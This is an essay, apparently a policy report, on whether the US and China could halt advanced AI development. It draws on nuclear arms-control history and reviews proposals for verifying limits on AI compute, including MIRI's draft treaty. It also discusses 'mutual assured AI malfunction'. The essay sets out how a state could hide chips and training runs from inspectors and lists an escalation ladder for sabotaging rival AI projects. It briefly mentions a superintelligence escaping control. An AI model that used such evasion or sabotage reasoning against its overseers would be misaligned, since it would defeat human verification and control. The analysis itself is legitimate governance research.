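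**South Korea and Taiwan** fit Gavin's and Miller's accounts well. President Park Chung-hee began a South Korean programme in the early 1970s, around the time the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. He arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Washington threatened to hold back reactor loans and reconsider the alliance, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. The security model explains why Park wanted a bomb, and Solingen's account explains why the threats worked on a country that depended on exports. Taiwan was just as dependent, but Washington had to stop it twice. In the 1970s Taiwan promised to end its work, but in 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was informing for the CIA fled to the United States with evidence that the work had continued.

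**South Africa** is harder to explain by American pressure. It built six bombs despite an arms embargo and limits on nuclear fuel. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after taking office in 1989, and the country joined the NPT in 1991. The security model would explain this by the fading Soviet threat and the withdrawal of Cuban troops from nearby Angola. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, which fits Solingen's argument, and many suspect that his government did not want to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. We cannot tell from this case which factor mattered most, because they all arose within about two years.

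**Ukraine** inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow kept the launch codes. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for money, reactor fuel and written assurances about its borders from the United States, Britain and Russia. Sagan cited the decision as an example of the norms model, because Ukraine wanted acceptance as a new European state. But Ukraine also needed the money and might have struggled to use or maintain the weapons. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. After Ukraine's experience, an American or Chinese leader would have good reason to ask what happens if they halt advanced AI and the other side breaks its promises.

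**North Korea** had much less to lose. It traded little with the United States and was already under sanctions, and its leaders did not need foreign investors to stay in power. It froze its plutonium production in 1994 in return for fuel oil and the promise of new reactors. The deal collapsed eight years later, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. It left the NPT in 2003, which the treaty allows at three months' notice, and tested a bomb in 2006.

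Sagan's view that different countries stop for different reasons fits these cases best. American pressure mattered most where the United States could take away something the country needed. Nobody has that power over the United States, and Washington has at most a little of it over China, through chips. The kind of pressure that stopped South Korea would therefore be a poor way to stop either of the two leaders in AI, although they could use it against other countries.

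### The leaders kept building

The NPT slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but did not stop the nuclear powers from building more. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had about seven bombs at the end of 1946. More than 10,000 warheads existed by 1959, nearly 40,000 when the NPT opened for signature, and about 70,000 in 1986.

The leaders first tried to limit each other's tests. In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a ban. The informal pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded. The Cuban missile crisis then frightened both superpowers, and in 1963 they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The ban greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it allowed underground tests, and each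 superpower carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

Limits on the weapons themselves came later. The main agreements were:

| Agreement | What it limited | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| **SALT I (1972)** | Launchers for long-range missiles | It expired in 1977 |
| **ABM Treaty (1972)** | Missile defences | The United States left in 2002 |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, which it banned | The United States left in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating |
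| **START I (1991)** | Long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | It expired in 2009 |
| **Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996)** | All nuclear explosions | It has never taken effect |
| **New START (2010)** | Deployed long-range warheads, missiles and bombers | It expired in February 2026 |

ControlAI cites SALT as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate, but SALT I limited launchers, not warheads, so both sides put multiple warheads on their missiles and their arsenals kept growing. A treaty that capped AI chips would have a similar weakness, because developers could find ways to train better models on the same chips.

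The deep cuts came with the end of the Cold War, when neither country needed so many weapons, and the treaties made the cuts predictable. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, said in WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China* that the treaty's legal limits had also stopped Russia from deploying more weapons. Russia was fighting in Ukraine and threatening the West during some of those years, so the treaty probably restrained it somewhat, though limited money and factory capacity may have too.

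The leading nuclear powers have come closest to a halt in testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991, the United States in 1992, and France and China in 1996. The United States has since accused Russia and China of very small tests, which both deny. The halt has lasted about 30 years, far longer than most people would have predicted in 1961, even though no treaty banning all tests is in force. But these countries stopped only after about 2,000 explosions, when further tests were worth less to them because they had working designs and computer simulations to help maintain them.

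### The limits in 2026

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Both countries said they were still keeping to the weapons limits.

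The New START treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which left the two largest nuclear arsenals, those of the United States and Russia, without a legal limit for the first time in more than 50 years (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year. Trump first called this a good idea but never formally replied, and he now wants a new treaty that includes China.

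China's foreign ministry called that request "neither fair nor reasonable" because China's arsenal is much smaller. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) puts the American and Russian arsenals at about 4,000 warheads each and projects that China will have about 1,000 by 2030. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France. A deal between the two leading countries becomes harder to renew when a third is catching up, and an AI deal between Washington and Beijing could later face the same problem.

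By late September no talks had begun. The Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits.

The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests starting with an agreement to warn each other before missile launches. It also cites the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks China would stay below the old American and Russian ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers even if it loaded every launcher it has. China might accept that ceiling because it would not have to give anything up. A common ceiling on AI would appeal to Beijing for much the same reason.

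SIPRI, a Stockholm institute, estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026 and says the total is still falling. But the number in military stockpiles, ready for possible use, rose by roughly 130 in a year to about 9,745. The total is falling only because countries are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

The NPT remains in force with 191 members, but they are finding it harder to agree. In May 2026 their five-yearly review conference ended without an agreed statement for the third time in a row. Members could not agree on a paragraph about Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a decision on improving future reviews, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

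Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock on a single regional dispute, as in 2015 and 2022. Wan (2026), in *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference*, thinks the argument over Iran hid the weakness of the draft. The record of the meeting supports Wan. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what negotiators had already removed or weakened, including criticism of growing arsenals and a call for a successor to New START. They had even dropped a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, a principle Biden and Xi had accepted in 2024. The American delegate said he was ready to accept this draft. Without the dispute over Iran, the members might have agreed on a text that committed the leading powers to very little.

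The failure does not release any member from the treaty. But BASIC's *A Broken Bargain?* warns that governments increasingly treat the treaty's promises as separate, even though members without nuclear weapons accepted limits partly because the nuclear powers promised to disarm. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty's next review is in 2031.

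### Would AI leaders stop sooner?

No leading nuclear power stopped before it had the weapon it feared facing. The two superpowers accepted limits after each could survive a first strike and retaliate, when another thousand warheads made little difference. This record supports the idea that two countries could agree to cap AI if both felt safe, but it gives much less support to the idea that they would halt just short of superintelligence.

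Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would similarly stop being useful. If they are right, each side would always be tempted to go a little further. But if Fearon is right that even a United States with superintelligent AI could not disarm China, both countries might decide they were already secure enough to accept a limit.

A country building advanced AI also has a selfish reason to stop that Truman did not have in 1950. A superintelligence that escaped control could destroy the country that made it, while an atomic bomb in storage is mainly dangerous to other people. But the danger from AI is harder to picture than a mushroom cloud, and many politicians still doubt it.

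Some people expect a disaster to change the major powers' minds about AI, and the nuclear record gives mixed evidence on this. Ten months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the danger, Washington and Moscow could not agree on Baruch's plan. Less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to ban most kinds of nuclear tests. By then both had the bomb, and the crisis had threatened both at once. If those differences explain the agreement, an AI scare that hit both countries would be more likely to bring them together than an accident in one, which might only convince the other that its rival was careless.

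The rules that kept other countries from getting the bomb would also be hard to apply to AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy depends on specific materials that are unevenly spread around the world. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent, since only a few companies can make them, but they have many ordinary uses. Anyone can also copy an AI model once its weights are public, whereas a country that wants a bomb has to build it.

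If Washington and Beijing managed to keep other countries from developing advanced AI, they would have fewer rivals and could more easily agree to slow down. But they could also keep racing each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for almost two decades after they signed the NPT.

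## Could a halt be checked?

In a trust dilemma, each government would keep to a halt if it were confident enough that the other would too. Inspections can raise that confidence even between governments that dislike each other. Suppose an American president thinks there is an even chance that China will secretly break an agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, with two equal states and a cost of catastrophe (*C*) of 2, he should pause only if he is at least 79 percent sure that China is complying. If inspectors would detect cheating 80 percent of the time and they find none, the chance that China is complying rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 percent, and he should keep to the halt. If they would detect it only half the time, the chance rises to 67 percent, and he should race.

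In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections help only if a cheater loses something by getting caught. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) explains that two rivals can cooperate if they expect to deal with each other many times and can spot cheating quickly. But if a secret project reached superintelligence first, there might be no later chance to punish the cheater, so inspectors would have to find the project before it finished.

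### Why inspections can make a state less safe

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020, summarised by Katzke and Futerman) argues that states sign few arms treaties, despite the high cost of weapons, because inspections have to prove that a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger it. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns what other weapons are there and where to aim at them. A rival won't trust an inspection that reveals too little, but the inspected state may prefer an arms race to one that reveals too much. For some weapons, no level of access satisfies both sides.

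Vaynman and Tristan Volpe added in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology make this problem worse. AI has both. Its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look more closely, and the armed forces and the economy use it widely, so a closer look exposes more secrets.

Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody yet depends on its product. They suggest keeping those data centres separate from the ones that run military AI, which would protect some secrets. But companies use the same kinds of chips to train new models and to serve customers, so a satellite can find a giant data centre without showing which it is used for.

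### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its germ weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, which supposedly made medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

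The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 but could not prove this to Moscow. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

The convention's members spent years negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials raised the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, saying that inspectors would probably miss real cheats while exposing the secrets of drug companies and of laboratories that worked on defences against germs.

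A germ weapons laboratory is much easier to hide than a large data centre, because it can be small and uses much the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory. But the Soviet germ weapons programme ran for more than 15 years before a defector exposed it, and a secret AI project might need only one or two years.

### What inspectors could check

New chips are probably the easiest thing to track, because few companies can make them. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to a data centre.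 Under the INF Treaty, American and Soviet inspectors similarly monitored the gates of missile factories in each other's countries.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Sales records would reveal most of them, but Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and a million of Nvidia's powerful H100 chips into China by 2025.

Satellites can already find large data centres by their size, their heat and the electrical substations beside them. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips.

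Electricity use could also reveal a large data centre. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines for that are visible in satellite images. A government could hide a data centre inside an aluminium smelter, which uses about as much power, so inspectors would have to visit smelters too. Electricity records would be of little use for finding a site with 1,000 chips, which needs about as much power as a few hundred American homes.

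Training runs are the hardest to check. An electricity meter shows that chips are busy, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. Inspectors could use two crude methods now. They could have the chips switched off and check that they stay off, or they could limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. A complete shutdown is therefore easier to verify than a slowdown, although it costs far more.

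Harack and colleagues describe a less costly method that would also protect secrets:

1. As a data centre works, its hardware produces a "cryptographic commitment", a short code calculated from the program and data in use. The code reveals nothing about them, but it lets anyone who sees them later check that nobody has altered them.
2. The inspected state then sends the real program and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
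3. The other state's tests run inside the neutral data centre and report only whether the work obeyed the rules.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce these codes. Engineers could also attach new devices to the network cables after perhaps only several months of focused work, though nobody knows what this would cost on a large scale. Building new checks into the chips would take years. Each government would also worry that the other had hidden something in the design, and the only known ways to examine every part of an advanced chip destroy it.

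Nobody has built the neutral data centre, and researchers do not yet know whether any of this equipment would withstand a determined state's hackers. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which experts try to cheat a proposed system, which would be an inexpensive way to find its weaknesses. Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack still described tools that protect secrets as something new that "could make AI governance credible".

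Governments could set up interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers much sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and they quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model, even given a huge budget. Inspectors could track where such people worked. But Harack and colleagues think human sources are too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project would risk prison, and his family might suffer too.

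The promise Bessent described, to keep humans involved in military decisions, would be even harder to check than a limit on training. Harack and colleagues expect AI in weapons to remain difficult to verify even after five years of work, because no army wants a rival studying the software in its drones.

### One complete proposal

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. They have written a full draft treaty to prevent this. Scher and Katzke both helped write the Oxford report, so these sources are not fully independent.

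The draft treaty measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses:

- **Below 10²² FLOP:** anyone can train a model without permission.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** training is illegal, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars.

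DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so nobody could legally train another like it. People could keep using existing models, but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had solved the problem of controlling superintelligence.

The draft also requires owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to list these groups. They would then update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. The draft would also make research into better training methods or more efficient AI chips illegal.

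Either government could ask for a surprise inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But every such inspection needs the agreement of the whole Executive Council, and at first the only members are the United States and China. Each could therefore block an inspection of itself, much as Moscow could block a complaint about germ weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule: an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect each government to rely on its own spies as well, but a refusal would certainly add to the suspicions that the inspection was meant to settle.

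A state that broke the rules could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack. A state that wanted to leave would first have to give a year's notice and hand over or destroy its larger groups of chips. A government that left in order to race would be unlikely to comply willingly. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each side disable the other's chips but left them out of the draft.

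MIRI believes its plan would be technically sufficient today, while the Oxford report says that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computation. The two differ mainly in how much secrecy they try to protect. MIRI's draft would put foreign inspectors in the data centres and switch off whatever they can't check. The Oxford report looks for methods that even armed forces and intelligence agencies could accept. A halt could therefore begin without new technology, but only if both governments feared superintelligence enough to give up some secrets.

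### What a cheating state would have to hide

How hard it is to cheat depends on how many chips a state needs. The table uses Scher and colleagues' estimates of training time and how easily a site could be found. The costs and power needs follow from their other figures and cover only the chips.

| H100s | Cost | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | $3 billion | 70 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
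| **10,000** | $300 million | 7 MW | 28 hours | Probably easy |
| **1,000** | $30 million | 0.7 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| **100** | $3 million | 70 kW | 4 months | Probably hard |
| **16** | $500,000 | 11 kW | 2 years | Hard |

A state with 1,000 hidden chips could break the limit in less than two weeks, but its model would be only about the size of the ones companies trained in 2024. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 300 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, would take those chips 32 years. Finishing it in four months would require 100,000 chips. Unless the state had much better algorithms than everyone else, it would need a site large enough for satellites to find.

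A government running a secret AI project during a halt would need to hide its chip purchases, construction work, power supply and the disappearance of top researchers from their usual jobs, and keep everyone involved quiet. If each of these five efforts had an independent 30 percent chance of failing and exposing the project, the chance of exposure would be 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent. A competent government would try to hide all five together, so the chances would not be independent and the true figure could be much lower.

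The first clue would be missing if the chips had been smuggled in before the treaty. If China had a million smuggled H100s and secretly kept 1 percent, it would have 10,000. Military data centres are another obvious hiding place, because the draft allows lighter inspections at sensitive sites.

### How quickly the checks would weaken

The most serious objection to limits on compute is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would need 27 times less, and 16 chips could train it in 27 days instead of two years. After five years, training would take three days. Inspectors could lower the limits, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong and perhaps impossible.

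METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, so the problem may now be growing faster. If algorithms alone were also improving twice as fast as before, compute needs would fall ninefold each year, and the checks would weaken as much in two and a half years as they would have in five.

This is why the draft bans research as well as large training runs. A ban would probably slow progress even if some people ignored it, because they would have few chips to test their ideas on and could not publish. But a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on new methods, and they would be much harder to find than a data centre. The research ban is the hardest part of the plan to enforce, and the limits on compute would not last long without it.

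By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models were above the 10²⁴ limit, including open ones that no treaty could recall. The draft would let people keep using the open models and aims only to prevent major improvements to them. But 16 H100s could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in 73 days, and a cluster that small does not need to be in a monitored facility. A cheat could therefore improve a good open model without a large site.

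The best open models are only months behind the frontier, so for each year a treaty is delayed, anyone who broke it could start from models about a year more advanced.

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is no longer safe, because AI agents now do too much of the engineering. Inspectors would also have to check how people were using existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be much harder and perhaps impossible.

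Most AI chips are in a small number of large data centres, so their spread around the world matters less. Scher and colleagues propose registering every site with more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and those with more than 1,000 by the tenth, and paying owners to hand chips over. Registering groups as small as 16 chips would take about two years. Data centres were still spreading to new countries in 2026, but large new sites are easy to find. AI chips typically last only a few years, so if inspectors controlled new production, the hidden stock would shrink.

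That reply depends on inspectors also controlling production in China. If Bessent is right that Chinese chips are many years behind, a secret Chinese factory could add little for now. But American export controls give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that Washington cannot trace through Western companies' records. The draft would also send inspectors into Chinese chip factories and ban research into better AI chips, both of which would give Beijing reason to see a halt as a trap.

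### Preparing before there is a deal

Governments could do much of the preparation before agreeing to a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with joint declarations and research on verification, then adding confidential lists of data centres and secure lines between officials. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing is a small step of this kind.

The best tools for checking a halt take the longest to build. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to report reliably on their own use would take two to five years to develop, and they saw little progress in the year after the estimate was published. If the two governments wait for a frightening accident before they fund this work, they will have to choose between letting each other's inspectors into their data centres and switching the chips off.

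## Could one power force another to stop?

If two governments cannot agree on a halt, or one thinks the other is cheating, one might try to stop the other's AI project by force. Refusing to sell chips to a rival slows its project, but the rival can keep working with the chips it has. Stopping the project altogether would take sabotage or a credible threat of it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

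In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to make such threats once superintelligence looks close. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplies training data to AI companies.

Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect China to see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence, whether or not the Americans could control the result. China would therefore have a reason to wreck the project first, and the United States would have the same reason to wreck a Chinese one. Since each can foresee this, neither should try to get superintelligence alone. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear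 powers hold back because each could destroy the other even after a surprise attack.

A government that wanted to stop a rival would start with mild measures and move to harsher ones:

1. It spies on the project to learn how close it is to success.
2. It secretly sabotages the work, for example by spoiling training runs.
3. It openly attacks the project's computers.
4. It physically attacks data centres or the power stations that supply them.
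5. It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Starting small gives the rival a chance to back down and shows the attacker whether harsher measures are necessary.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think this standoff will arise by default, but that governments must work to keep it stable. They recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack and how they would escalate. They also want governments to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to allow inspections that can distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) reduces the requirements to two, that each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it.

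This plan would require a government to leave its most valuable technology somewhat exposed to enemy hackers, whereas Aschenbrenner wants the government to secure the labs.

### A threat that has to work in advance

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a surprise nuclear attack would be worthwhile. The attacker gains *V* if it destroys the rival's whole arsenal, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers damage *D* from retaliation. In both cases it also loses *I*. Attacking makes sense only if *V* is greater than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, *V* must exceed 910 when π is 10 percent, but only about 12 when π is 90 percent. A country with a well-protected arsenal keeps π low for any attacker, so it can wait.

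The paper assumes that the loser of a race to AGI could not retaliate, because the winner would dominate it in every field. Fearon would disagree, since the loser would still have its nuclear weapons. But if the assumption is right, waiting is dangerous, and a threat has to stop the leader before it wins.

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by the AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney, points out that a victim of a nuclear attack knows whom to punish, whereas sabotage can be hard to trace. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM means pre-empting a rival, not retaliating, and say this answers some of the essay's objections. They argue that a government that expects its project to fail has less reason to start it, whoever does the sabotage.

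The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 points to a state, and a failed attempt would leave it 10 points worse off than never trying. If sabotage works with probability *q*, trying is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 10*q* points on average, so the state should still try unless *q* is above about 91 percent.

Three RAND researchers, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observed that a state loses much the same thing by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. If trying and failing is no worse than stopping, only the certainty of failure would deter a state from trying. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that a saboteur would probably have to threaten wider attacks as well, which makes war more likely.

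Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even if the rival kept going. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and it might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. A government that ignored every warning would also reveal how determined it was. This is a more modest claim than the original one, that no state would dare to try, because it describes a slower and perhaps safer race rather than a halt.

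### Delaying a project or ending it

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a project. Developers watch training runs closely and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Malware designed to destroy chips would have to work on different kinds of hardware run by different companies, and operators could cut the power before it spread. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country could rebuild its data centres or spread its training across many sites, some of them underground.

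Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars of hardware, in buildings too big and hot to bury easily. They also think a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They are probably right that the largest sites are hard to hide, since satellites can find them, but destroying them all would be harder than finding them. The RAND critic Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without using nuclear weapons.

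Even a delay could matter a lot in a close race. If the United States is seven months ahead and sabotage delays it by nine months, China takes a two-month lead. The United States would then have a strong reason to sabotage China. If each delays the other equally, the gap stays the same and both move more slowly. Something similar happened in role-playing exercises that MIRI describes about a race to superintelligence, where the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects but both kept making progress. A few games are weak evidence, but they fit the view that sabotage would at most slow AI development.

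### Knowing when to attack

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that one clear trigger for sabotage would be a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no people involved. MIRI objects that a government that waited for this would be acting at the last possible moment. Companies could also approach that point gradually, handing a little more of the work to AI each month so that no single step seemed worth a war, and by 2026 they had already begun to do so.

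Hendrycks and Khoja think fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that a vague threat can deter. American generals have indicated that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. The comparison favors MAIM a little, because automated research happens inside a company's computers and is harder to see than a power grid failure.

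In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold explains why spies might misjudge a rival's progress. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because it needed so little computing power. Spies also have many labs to watch, and a breakthrough might come faster than they could report it. The spying could itself provoke a crisis, because an agent who learns how far a lab has got may also be stealing its methods.

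False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one in 20 suspicious projects is an attempt to build superintelligence, and spies correctly identify 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 90 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would catch 45 of the 50 dangerous ones but also wrongly flag 95 harmless ones. If every flagged project were attacked, about two thirds of the attacks would hit harmless projects.

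Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to allow them. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a government needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to get the inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja would begin with ordinary spying and add inspections over time. They see MAIM as a temporary arrangement, perhaps for some years, until better verification can replace it.

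They also say that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but a policy of attacking on suspicion makes each mistake more harmful. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### The risk of war

An attacker would have to worry about retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American policy review in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough. A Chinese leader might therefore decide that trying to stop American superintelligence was riskier than allowing it. The United States could encourage that conclusion by threatening massive retaliation.

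Better computer security could make a crisis worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if hackers could no longer damage AI projects, the standoff would depend entirely on threats to fire missiles. A government would then have no way to show that it was serious without killing people on a nuclear power's territory.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider a bid for total dominance itself an act of war, so they regard sabotaging it as self-defence. They expect others to accept this view, as governments came to accept mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But each government would need to know that its rival had accepted the view too. If China thought its sabotage was self-defence and the United States thought it was an unprovoked attack on a private company, the two could escalate without either believing it had started the war.

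### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Governments have been trying to stop each other's nuclear programmes by force, or considering it, for decades.

| Target | Action | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China, 1963–64** | The United States considered an attack but did not carry one out | None; officials expected four or five years at best | Tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967 |
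| **Iraq, 1981** | Israel bombed a reactor | Disputed | Started a larger, secret programme |
| **Iran, about 2009–10** | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges | From very little to about two years | Installed many more centrifuges |
| **Iran, June 2025** | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | From a few months to two years | Restricted inspections |

China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, so attacking it was far less dangerous than it would be now. In July President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested. The following April, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided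 they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

American officials also knew less than they thought. In August, intelligence analysts predicted that China would not test a nuclear weapon before the end of the year, because they could not see where it would get enough plutonium. China tested one in October, using enriched uranium. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson tell this history in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

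**Iraq** bought its Osirak reactor from France. In 1979 saboteurs blew up reactor parts in a French port, and the next year a leading scientist from the programme was murdered in Paris. Neither stopped the project, so in June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed the reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq's weapons effort had lacked direction until then, and that the attack convinced Saddam Hussein to start a determined one in secret. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said the secret programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000. Hamza was unreliable on other matters, but inspectors found a huge hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

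Supporters of the attack reply that Iraq might have got a bomb sooner with the reactor, and nobody can rule that out. Israel succeeded more clearly in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria that the Syrians never rebuilt. But Syria had relied on North Korean help and had much less expertise of its own, so it is a poor comparison for the United States or China.

**Iran** is the longest-running test of sabotage. Most experts believe that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, malware that made centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant spin until they broke. MIRI cites an estimate that it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. American officials claimed it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but the plant's output of enriched uranium kept rising. By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, roughly twice as many as before the attack.

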